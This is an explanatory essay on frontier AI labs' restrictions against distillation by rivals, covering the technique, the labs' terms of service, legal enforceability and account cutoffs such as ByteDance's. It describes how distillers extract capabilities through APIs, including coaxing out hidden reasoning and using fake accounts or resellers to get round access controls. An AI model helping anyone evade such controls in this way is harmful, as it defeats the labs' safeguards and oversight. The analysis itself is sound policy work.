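# Safety and commercial motives in AI labs' restrictions on distillation by rivals

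## How distillation copies a model and how motives can be told apart

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it, often to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid rivals to distill their models. They close the accounts of companies they suspect of doing so and hide their models' reasoning text. The labs say these restrictions are for safety, because a rival could copy a dangerous capability without the safeguards that prevent its misuse. Critics reply that the restrictions protect the labs' market position.

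People often confuse two questions in this dispute: why a lab adopted a restriction and what the restriction does. Answering either one requires knowing what a distiller gets.

### From prompts to a student

The simplest form of distillation has three steps. The developer chooses a set of prompts, collects the teacher's answers to them, and fine-tunes the student on the prompt-answer pairs. (Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller, chosen set of data.) The developer usually gets the answers through the teacher's API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model and receive its outputs.

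*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that the choice of prompts decides which skills the student picks up. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical distillation prompt, which asks the company's model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

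The third step is ordinary language-model training. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the teacher's answer, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that a student with parameters $\theta$ assigns to a token. Fine-tuning adjusts $\theta$ to lower

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where the outer sum runs over all the stored pairs. The loss is small when the student would have written the teacher's answer itself, token by token.

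In an older form of distillation, the student has more to learn from because it trains on the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs. It therefore also learns which alternatives the teacher gave nearly as much probability. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that "distillation" now covers much more, including training on plain text from an API. An outside distiller normally has access only to the text.

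In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) ran the whole procedure with 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Teacher and student were both small models from the Qwen family. By comparison, the campaigns that the labs have reported ranged up to millions of exchanges.

### What reasoning and grading add

A distiller might ask the teacher, *A train leaves at 14:10, arrives at 16:45 and covers 186 km. What was its average speed?* If the teacher returns only its result, the distiller's data contain that question and "72 km/h". The student can learn from this that such questions call for a number and a unit, but it learns very little about how to find the number.

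Suppose the distiller also obtains the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. It might read: "The journey took 2 hours 35 minutes. 186 divided by 2.35 is about 79. But 35 minutes is not 0.35 of an hour, so count in minutes. That makes 155, and 186 divided by 155 is 1.2 km a minute, or 72 km an hour." The student trains on every step, including the mistake and the check that caught it. In the formula, $y$ has grown from a handful of tokens to several dozen, and the student receives a correction on each. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier labs, describes distillers collecting such triplets of prompt, answer and reasoning.

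Jiang measured something close to this difference. On 500 competition maths problems, a student trained on the teacher's full answers scored 67.8%, while one trained on the same answers with the working removed scored 31.4%. The gap probably overstates what the working teaches, because the second student did worse than the base model had before distillation. Bare answers seem to have taught it to skip steps it could already perform. The teacher ran with its separate thinking mode off, so its working appeared in the visible answer, and the result is only indirect evidence about traces that a lab hides. In programming, the stripped data did no harm (93.9% against 91.5%), which Jiang attributes to finished code already containing the method.

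Jiang concludes more generally from the experiment that whatever makes an output useful to a customer also makes it useful to a distiller. Someone learning mathematics, for example, wants to see the working, just as a distiller does.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student might write eight answers to the train question, and the teacher marks each one. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which changes a model so that it earns more reward, then makes the well-marked attempts more likely. An attempt that ends in 79 km/h gets a low mark. The student learns from the teacher's judgement of its own attempts, so it doesn't have to imitate the teacher's prose. A few lines of code could mark the train question for free, but a capable teacher is worth paying for when no simple check exists. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language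 with every feature intact. Anthropic says it found the Chinese lab DeepSeek using Claude this way, through tasks that asked it to grade against a rubric.

### What distillation is not

Distillation does not use the teacher's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights has an exact copy of the model, including its trained habit of declining some requests, and can run it immediately. A distiller has a large collection of text and a different model that has become somewhat more like the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum notes that how much more alike they become depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and how much computing power is available for training on them.

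The labs accept the distinction, at least when they describe particular incidents. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the operators had manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at reasoning that OpenAI keeps from users, but had broken no encryption and compromised no database. Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is a poor legal description too, because copyright and patents do not fit and trade-secret law is hard to apply to text that any account holder can obtain. On this reading, distillers break the law most clearly when they use false identities and similar means to get around access controls.

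A forbidden distillation is just as hard to tell from a permitted one by looking at the training run. A lab that distils its own model may have better material, since it can use the teacher's internal states as well as its text, but it too trains a student on what a teacher produces. As examples of permitted distillation, CNAS mentions Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions that anyone can download, and OpenAI, which offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher's owner has forbidden it, and the labs also call this illicit or adversarial distillation, or a distillation attack.

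Those names differ in the conduct they cover. OpenAI's definition covers any systematic and unauthorized use of a model's outputs to train or improve another model. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for distillation that benefits a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, so an American start-up that used fake accounts for the same purpose would fall outside the definition. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, warns in *The distillation panic*, on the site Interconnects, that careless talk of attacks could make a broad and ordinary technique seem criminal.

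### Three layers of safeguards

The labs' case depends on the claim that distillation copies a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. Safeguards here are whatever stops a model from helping with serious harm, and they are in three places.

The innermost layer of protection is in the model's weights, since developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a pathogen. The next layer consists of classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI, while preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, warned that these checks might slow, pause or stop a task, and that a flagged task sent through the API would stop. The outermost layer restricts who can use a model and for what. For Daybreak, its programme for access to its specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI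 requires identity verification, limits on approved uses and legal attestations, according to The Next Web. The labs acknowledge that these protections are imperfect, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers protections in the model and the system around it, along with their known limitations.

Trained refusals are the only one of these layers that a student could learn from a model's outputs, because a refusal is text like any other answer. But the student will learn to refuse only if the distiller sends requests that the teacher refuses and keeps the refusals in the training data. A distiller who wants coding skill has no reason to do either. A classifier leaves at most a gap or an error message in place of an answer, and the classifier itself stays on the lab's servers. Account checks leave no trace in the text.

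Distillation therefore cannot carry over the two outer layers. The student's developer has to build them, and a developer who releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, cannot make the people who download it keep them in place. Only experiments can show whether the refusals survive. A distilled model can still have safeguards, because its developer can train refusals and run classifiers of its own. The labs' claims on this point vary in strength. Anthropic states flatly that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, and two sentences later says that they are unlikely to retain them. The Frontier Model Forum opens its brief by saying that distillers can copy capabilities "without necessarily" copying the safety measures, but when discussing coding skills it asserts that distilled models have learned little or nothing of their source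 models' safety training. Only the cautious "without necessarily" claim follows from how distillation works, and the stronger claims need evidence from actual models.

### The two arguments

With these pieces one can write out the safety argument, which the labs make in prose, as a series of premises:

1. Frontier models have capabilities that could help people do serious harm, above all in cyberattacks and biology.
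2. The labs' safeguards keep most users from drawing on those capabilities.
3. Training on a frontier model's outputs gives a student a substantial share of them, earlier than its developer would have reached them alone.
4. The student does not get safeguards comparable to the teacher's, either from the teacher or from its own developer.
5. Restrictions on distillation prevent or delay enough of this to matter.

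Therefore the restrictions reduce the risk of serious harm.

An obvious objection to the third premise is that if the teacher refuses dangerous requests, its outputs should contain nothing dangerous to learn. OpenAI answers in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that skills carry over, so a student trained on many harmless outputs about coding and defensive security may learn things that are equally useful to an attacker. This is plausible, but it makes nearly all competent technical output a potential hazard. Sokhansanj grants that the argument is important but holds that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes near the frontier, or whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. If they do, the restrictions would prevent little even if the first four premises were all true.

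The fourth premise concerns an unguarded copy, meaning a model that has gained another's dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) judges a copy by whether it has "proportionally robust safeguards". Anthropic also warns that foreign labs can feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. This second argument doesn't depend on the fourth premise, because the concern is who owns the model, and it would remain even if the model reliably refused harmful requests from the public. The two arguments are usually grouped together as security concerns, but they call for different restrictions.

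The commercial argument runs as follows:

1. A lab spends very large sums on training a frontier model and has to earn them back by selling access.
2. A rival that distils the model gets much of its capability in less time and for less money.
3. The rival can therefore charge less, or give its model away.
4. Customers move to the rival, and the lab loses income and its lead.
5. Restrictions on distillation prevent or delay enough of this to matter.

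Therefore the restrictions protect the lab's business.

This commercial motive is not disreputable, and the labs are open about its main premise. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies that argue distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities faster and more cheaply. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* adds that companies that must recover billions in training costs are then undercut by companies that don't have to. OpenAI mentions the commercial issue only briefly, with the phrase "Beyond intellectual property concerns", before turning to safety. Sokhansanj responds that frontier labs have themselves learned from open-source software, published research and other people's writing, so a complaint about free-riding cannot justify very broad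 limits on others.

The safety and commercial arguments both depend on distillation working well and on restrictions holding it back. Proof that rivals gain a great deal from Claude's outputs would therefore support both equally and wouldn't help an observer identify Anthropic's reasons. But whether the copy has safeguards is crucial to the safety argument and makes no difference to the commercial one.

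### Five tests of motive

A lab can have both motives, and the balance between them can differ among the people inside it. Public statements are limited evidence of motive, because a company with purely commercial reasons would still benefit from talking about safety. How a restriction is designed and used is better evidence. The five tests below are meant to help interpret the cases and are not an established method.

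1. Whom does the restriction cover? A lab that fears unguarded copies would restrict anyone likely to make one, including a group with nothing to sell. A lab that fears for its market would restrict anyone who builds a competing product, including a company whose model could not help with a weapon if it tried. A rule that turns on the word "compete" points to the market.

2. Is a rival with good safeguards exempt? If the fourth premise of the safety argument is what troubles the lab, then a competitor whose refusals, classifiers and account checks match the lab's own should be able to get permission. An actual exemption of this kind would be strong evidence of a safety motive. Its absence is weaker evidence the other way, because the lab would have to inspect the rival's safeguards and trust that they will last. Nor would a lab that worries about foreign armies offer one to a company under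 a hostile government.

3. Does the restriction tighten with danger or with competition? Here one compares dates. A lab may act when its own evaluations place a model above a threshold for cyber or biological risk, or it may act when a cheap rival appears. Unfortunately the most capable model tends to be the most dangerous and the most valuable to copy, so the dates can coincide. It then helps to look at which outputs the lab protects. If it guards reasoning about tax returns as closely as reasoning about viruses, danger is not setting the level, unless OpenAI is right that harmless outputs also transfer harmful skills.

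4. What does the restriction cost the lab? A company that gives up something it would have kept on commercial grounds alone has shown that it cares about something else.

5. Does the lab apply it consistently? This covers allies and investors as well as adversaries, and it covers the lab's own conduct. Elon Musk testified in his suit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another, as Sokhansanj recounts. A lab that trains on its rivals' outputs while forbidding them to train on its own would be hard to credit with a principle about safeguards, unless its own safeguards really are better. Uneven enforcement proves less, since a lab can only act against the distillers it detects.

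The fourth test is easy to misapply. Anthropic has said that its defences led it to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Even if the company's figures are right, we can't infer from the refusal whether its motive was safety or profit, because the customers it turned away were, by its account, using Claude to build competing models. Suppose that a distiller would pay a lab $10 million for access and that the resulting model would then take $100 million of the lab's sales. A lab that cared only about profit would refuse the $10 million. CNAS, which favours stronger measures against distillation, also says that enabling a competitor costs American developers more than they earn from its API use.

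Other commercial losses are better evidence of a lab's motives. A lab might turn away a customer who will never compete with it because the customer's safeguards are poor. It might license its model to a rival with good safeguards and accept the lost sales. It might make its product worse for everyone by hiding reasoning that paying users want to see, though this could still be profitable if it slowed a rival enough. In each case, the question is whether the lab would have accepted the loss for the sake of profit alone.

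Knowing a lab's motive would not settle what its restriction achieves. Suppose a lab blocks a rival purely to protect its sales, and the rival would otherwise have distilled the lab's skill at finding software flaws and released the result as an open-weight model with no working safeguards. The block delays that release by as much as it would have if the lab had acted out of concern for safety. A lab may also be sincere about safety and still achieve nothing, because distillers get round the restriction or could have learned the same skill elsewhere.

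Motive still matters later, when safety and profit favor different decisions. A lab that restricts distillation for profit has good reason to keep blocking a careful rival whose copy would endanger no one, and to sell permission to a careless rival once the fee exceeds the expected loss of sales.

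## Terms of service that forbid training rival models on outputs

Anyone who opens an account with a frontier lab agrees not to train certain models on the outputs of the lab's models. OpenAI and Google had this restriction in their terms by March 2023, well before they began publicly accusing rivals of distillation. These clauses are useful evidence of the labs' motives because they specify whom the labs meant to stop.

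### What customers agree to

OpenAI's business customers accept a Services Agreement labeled version 050125, apparently for May 2025. Anthropic restricts training in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, for businesses, and its *Usage Policy*, for everyone who uses Claude. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists the commercial terms as effective 17 June 2025 (*Anthropic Commercial Terms*) and the usage policy as effective 12 November 2026 (*Anthropic API Usage Policy*). Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, for developers who build on Gemini models, took effect on 23 March 2026.

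| Document | What the customer may not do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Services Agreement | Use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Models that mainly classify or organise data, if the customer keeps them in-house; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its services |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Use Claude to build a competing product or service, including a competing model | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
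| Anthropic, usage policy | Train any AI model on outputs | Prior authorization from Anthropic |
| Google, Gemini API terms | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | None in the clause |

OpenAI restricts how customers use outputs, while Google's and Anthropic's commercial terms more broadly restrict how customers use the service. If a start-up asks Claude to write the billing software for its own chatbot but trains the chatbot entirely on other data, it has distilled nothing but has arguably used Claude to build a competing product. A developer who asks Gemini to fix a rival model's training code has arguably breached Google's terms in the same way. The safety argument against distillation doesn't justify banning the billing software, since the chatbot learns nothing from Claude.

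The contracts leave open who counts as a competitor. OpenAI's agreement includes a list of definitions but does not define "compete". Because its restriction covers models that compete with any of OpenAI's products and services, each new product may enlarge the set of forbidden models. Google gives narrower examples of what models may not compete with, naming the Gemini API and AI Studio, its development tool.

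Anthropic gives more guidance in its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* Customers may train models that do not compete with Claude, such as tools for sentiment analysis, summarization or semantic search, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. The page also forbids "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which is hard to reconcile with the permissions, because a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's outputs normally uses Claude's labels as its targets. The usage policy, read literally, also forbids that classifier unless Anthropic has authorized it. The help page may count as authorization, but a cautious customer would ask Anthropic.

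### Is safety in the wording?

None of the four clauses makes safety a condition. Anthropic put its commercial clause under the heading "Trust and Safety; Restrictions", but the same contract provides that section titles do not affect its meaning. The usage policy comes closer to a safety rule, because Anthropic describes it as a way to prevent real-world harm and its ban applies to any model, competing or not. But the ban is in the section on platform abuse, next to stolen payment methods and unauthorized reselling, while weapons and cyberattacks have their own sections.

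On the help page, Anthropic gives a safety reason and a commercial one. The safety reason is that models trained on Claude's outputs "won't have our safety measures" and Anthropic cannot monitor how people use them. The commercial reason is that customers would be using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors, and Anthropic compares its rule with what other software providers expect of their customers. Both reasons are consistent with allowing narrow tools such as a sentiment classifier, which neither takes Claude's customers nor helps anyone build a weapon. But Anthropic's list forbids a general chatbot even if its developer has excellent safeguards, which the commercial reason supports and the safety reason does not.

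OpenAI's exception for classifiers is better evidence of its motives. A company may train a spam filter on OpenAI's outputs and run it internally. Selling the filter doesn't make it more dangerous, but the company then loses the exception and must argue that the filter does not compete with OpenAI.

So the clauses do badly on the first two tests of a safety motive. They restrict training based on competition, and they contain no exemption for a careful rival. Anthropic reserves the right to approve exceptions, but neither document gives criteria for approval. The usage policy does invite people to apply for looser safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic can evidently make permission in dangerous fields depend on who is asking, but it names no similar programme for training.

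The wording of these clauses is only moderate evidence about motive. Bans on building a competing product are common in software contracts, and "competes with us" is much easier to apply than "has proportionally robust safeguards". A lab sincerely worried about safety might therefore have adopted the usual wording, though a lab without those worries could also have written all of these clauses.

### How the wording changed

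By 14 March 2023, OpenAI's (2023) terms forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), last modified on the same day, were broader and forbade users to develop any "machine learning models or related technology" with the services, whether or not the result competed with Google.

OpenAI soon allowed some harmless uses. By August 2023, its *Business Terms* (2023) made exceptions for in-house classifiers and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models, and the current agreement repeats them with small changes. The short ban, without these exceptions, still applies to individual users, both in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and in the terms that took effect on 1 January 2026, which ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* summarizes.

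Google meanwhile based its restrictions for business users on competition. In May 2023, its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* barred cloud customers from developing models that compete with the Google Cloud Platform. By March 2024, an earlier edition of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* instead barred models that compete with the Gemini API or AI Studio. Google seems to have kept a broader rule for the general public. ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service* describes a ban on using Google's AI-generated content to develop any machine-learning models.

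Anthropic's commercial clause has changed little since March 2024. The *Vertex Commercial Terms* (2024), for customers who use Claude through Google's cloud, already had the present wording then, except for the ban on reselling. In an older usage policy, Anthropic forbade customers to train a model on "prompts and results" and called this "model scraping". The current policy adds the term "model distillation" and allows the practice with authorization.

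These dates bear on the third test, whether a restriction tightens with danger or with competition. The central prohibitions were in place by early 2023 or 2024, and the labs have barely changed them while their models became far more capable. The wording has therefore not followed either danger or competition very closely. The explanation has changed, however. In *Preserved thinking*, a notice about a technical defence, Anthropic cites its commercial terms and then justifies stopping distillation with the safety argument, which does not appear in those terms.

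### Licences that allow it

Some developers allow others to train competing models on their models' outputs. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model, barred people from using outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin its name with "Llama" as credit. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that permits nearly everything, and expressly allowed others to distil it. OpenAI itself released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, which has no rule against training competitors.

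OpenAI thus bans rivals from training on the outputs of its hosted models but not on those of gpt-oss, which anyone can download. Safety and commercial motives can both explain this difference. A ban on distilling gpt-oss would protect nobody, because anyone can already remove the refusals from a downloaded model, and OpenAI has little income from gpt-oss to defend. Meta's naming rule is more clearly commercial, since it advertises Llama and does nothing for safety.

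Permissive licences can also let developers avoid the strict contracts. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs. If that is right, a developer who trains on R1's outputs may acquire some of OpenAI's capabilities with DeepSeek's permission, without accepting OpenAI's terms.

### What a lab could win in court

OpenAI and Anthropic both assign to the customer whatever rights they have, "if any", in their models' outputs. They may have none, because American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The US Copyright Office concluded in the same year that writing a prompt does not by itself generally make someone the author of the result, so much of a model's output probably has no copyright owner. Anthropic makes its assignment conditional on compliance with its terms, so if a distiller breaches them, Anthropic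 may keep any rights it has in the outputs.

Without copyright, a lab has to rely mainly on the contract. It would need to show that a valid contract existed, that the customer broke it and that the lab suffered a loss.

To enforce its terms, a lab must first connect the account holder with the company that trained the model, which is difficult if the account is in a false name. Proving the breach is harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI must show that the customer used outputs to develop a competing model, but the training happens on the customer's own computers. Anthropic also forbids attempts to do this, and requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of Claude.

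OpenAI's terms leave it better placed than Anthropic to recover profits lost to a distiller. Suppose a distiller paid a lab $10 million over the past year and the resulting model then cost the lab $100 million in profit. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap other damages at the fees of the previous twelve months, so Anthropic could recover at most $10 million, and perhaps much less, unless a court refused to apply the limits. OpenAI's agreement lifts the exclusion of lost profits when a customer breaks the clause that contains the training ban. It has a similar twelve-month cap, but the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, and a deliberate distiller would struggle to argue that its conduct was not wilful. In principle, OpenAI could therefore claim the whole $100 million.

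Both contracts require arbitration for most disputes but let the lab ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. An injunction would suit a lab better than damages if the distiller had offices or assets within the court's jurisdiction.

A company that proves a breach of its terms might still lose. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that it is doubtful whether such terms can be enforced. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. If Congress has left a text free for all to copy, a company that controls its reuse through a standard contract comes close to creating a private copyright. A federal court in California reasoned similarly in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), when it dismissed the social network's claims against a company that had copied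 public posts. But in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of uncopyrightable telephone listings, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who accept it. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful use, which is a problem for clauses that forbid using outputs to "compete".

The reasoning in *ProCD* also shows the limit of a contract, which binds only the parties to it. Someone who buys a file of logged conversations with Claude has promised Anthropic nothing. The seller has probably broken the rule against helping a third party build a competing model, and Anthropic could pursue the seller. To pursue the buyer, it would need other grounds, such as proof that the buyer knew of the contract and induced the seller to break it. This gap appeared as early as March 2023, when academic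 researchers built the chatbot Vicuna by fine-tuning a Meta model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a public sharing site.

Labs have shown little interest in testing these terms in court. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or an injunction under them. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms, but by the next day it had announced no lawsuits against them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Fortune). The clauses matter more as grounds for suspending customers. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the training ban without going to court.

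### The competition objection

A supplier that forbids its customers to compete with it is open to objection under competition law. The objection is stronger because several labs have the same rule, so a start-up that wants to train a general chatbot on a frontier model's outputs cannot avoid OpenAI's ban by switching to Anthropic or Google.

California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe. It is unusually strict about agreements that restrain anyone from a lawful business, especially when they restrain employees. For agreements between companies, the California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges must ask whether the restraint harms competition more than it helps.

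The labs can reasonably reply that a company generally has no duty to train its competitors, and that a customer who accepts the clause can still build a rival model from other data or from the outputs of permissively licensed models. If anyone could copy a frontier model cheaply through its API, fewer companies would pay to develop one, and competition might suffer in the long run. This argument supports a ban on using outputs as training data fairly well. It is much weaker support for Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build a competing product of any kind, because the start-up with the billing software has bought programming help at the listed price and isn't free-riding on Claude's training.

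American precedent suggests that a lab would struggle to answer the competition objection by pointing to safety. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Court held that the danger of competition itself was no defence. The case does not settle the matter for labs, because it concerned an agreement among competitors, whereas each lab makes separate contracts with its customers. A lab that tried the safety argument would still want its clause to mention safety.

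### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics answer the labs' complaints by pointing to the labs' own training data. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* collects the main examples. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books. That was around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Lichtenberg. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, and OpenAI faces twelve copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, but had received no reply by publication.

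The labs could have distinguished distillation from their own training on copyrighted work. Distillers who open accounts accept a contract, while most authors whose work the labs used had no contract with them. Anthropic also told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on copyrighted works is fair use partly because it "does not prevent the sale of the original works". A distilled chatbot competes directly with the model it learned from. Both distinctions are open to challenge. Many writers believe that AI text does compete with theirs, and downloading books from pirate libraries is no more respectable than opening accounts under false names. In the music publishers' case, Anthropic argued that it could not have licensed enough material for a model like Claude "at any price". Anthropic refuses to serve China, so a Chinese lab could make the same argument about Claude's outputs, and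 it would be more literally true.

The charge doesn't refute the safety argument, which doesn't depend on how a lab acquired its own training data. If Claude can help someone attack a power grid, a copy without safeguards is equally dangerous whether Claude was trained on purchased or pirated books.

The charge does count against the complaint about free-riding. It also bears on the test of consistency, since a lab that defends unlicensed copying when it benefits and condemns it when it loses gives outsiders less reason to trust its stated principles. Google left itself especially open to the charge by calling distillation "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft" in a February 2026 report quoted by Computer Weekly.

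## Cutting off rivals' accounts, from ByteDance in 2023 to Cursor in 2026

AI labs have cut off rivals and companies that rivals were buying. Between December 2023 and August 2025, OpenAI cut off ByteDance, and Anthropic cut off Windsurf and then OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor because it feared that Cursor's new owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, would break its terms, as Musk's xAI had already done. Only ByteDance lost access over a claim that it had trained a model on the lab's outputs. Anthropic's two cutoffs were about supplying a competitor, and it did not publicly accuse Windsurf or OpenAI of distillation.

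### ByteDance and Project Seed

On 15 December 2023 The Verge reported, based on leaked internal documents, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had secretly used OpenAI's API to build its own language model under the name Project Seed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*, the documents showed ByteDance using the API at nearly every stage of development, including training and evaluation. Employees discussed on the company's messaging system how to hide the evidence through "data desensitization".

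OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that customers must follow the usage policies so that the technology is "used for good", but named no particular danger. The spokesperson also called ByteDance's use of the API minimal, which seems to contradict The Verge's report. TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance’s access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023) reports that ByteDance got most of its access through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which probably explains the discrepancy. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models there under its own contracts, so OpenAI had suspended the account that ByteDance used less.

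ByteDance denied breaking OpenAI's terms but conceded some of the facts. In a statement quoted in the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*, it said that a few engineers had used the API early in 2023 for an experimental model that it never meant to release. This work stopped in April, when the company introduced a protocol for complying with the terms. TechNode reports that ByteDance also acknowledged using GPT-generated data to "annotate the model" and removing it only around the middle of the year. If both statements are accurate, the data stayed in use for some months after the experiment ended.

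ByteDance had admitted to a form of distillation, because a model trained on data annotated by GPT learns to reproduce GPT's labels. How much distillation it had done and whether it had really stopped remained in dispute. The Verge's sources said ByteDance was still using the API to evaluate Doubao, its chatbot for the Chinese market. This would have helped it build a competitor, but comparing a model's answers with GPT's is distillation only if the answers or the scores are then used in training.

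OpenAI's research gives some reason to doubt that a copy of GPT-4 without safeguards would have been very dangerous at the time. In January 2024 the company published an experiment in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked through the steps of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, which is roughly what a rival would have had after successfully distilling the model without adding safeguards. OpenAI found that GPT-4 improved performance mildly at most, and the effect was not statistically significant. However, the experiment was small and covered only biology.

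Even so, ByteDance is the hardest of these cases to explain by commercial motives alone. OpenAI could not inspect ByteDance's safeguards. Chinese regulation required the company to screen Doubao's answers, but mainly for politically forbidden content, and a model can pass such screening and still help someone make a weapon. If the leaked documents were accurate, ByteDance had also planned to conceal what it was doing, so its assurances about safety would have been hard to trust. The argument about foreign armies and intelligence services also applies to a company under Chinese jurisdiction, even if its model behaves well. OpenAI gave none of these reasons in December 2023, though it may have had them in mind.

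OpenAI does not seem to have published the result of its investigation. ByteDance still had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The Information, another technology news site, reported in 2024 that TikTok was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for them as of March that year. Microsoft made that sale, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but it shows that the suspension did little to separate ByteDance from the technology. Anyone at ByteDance who wanted to distill the models would still have had a large supply of outputs, with only Microsoft's monitoring and ByteDance's own protocol to prevent their use.

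### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a broader rule that excluded any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region where Anthropic does not sell. It already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Under the new rule, a games studio in Singapore with a parent company in Shanghai would lose access even if it used Claude only to write dialogue.

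Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. The second was that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that serve the Chinese military. The third was that subsidiaries could distil Claude to advance their own AI and compete globally with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. This last reason is both a security argument and a commercial one, since Anthropic is one of the trusted companies whose market the rule would protect.

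The rule does fairly well on the first test of motive, which is whom a restriction covers. The games studio will never sell a language model, and a lab worried only about competitors would have kept it as a customer. The rule also does well on the test of cost, since an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the company would lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Much of that money presumably came from ordinary businesses, so giving it up is better evidence of a motive beyond competition than refusing income from suspected distillers.

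Caution is warranted because the figure comes from Anthropic and the company may gain something in return for the lost sales. Anthropic was seeking business from the American government and campaigning for stricter controls on exports of AI chips to China, both of which would be awkward for a company that sold to Chinese groups through Singapore. The rule also has no exemption for an owner with good safeguards, but safeguards would not stop a government from demanding data.

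The rule's effect on ByteDance appeared in November 2025, when the company removed Claude from the version of its code editor, Trae, offered outside China. Trae still offered other companies' models, so ByteDance lost a selling point but not an essential supply. Some Chinese labs still reached Claude covertly through resellers, so the rule probably did more to stop companies that were open about their ownership than those willing to lie about it.

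### Windsurf and its would-be owner

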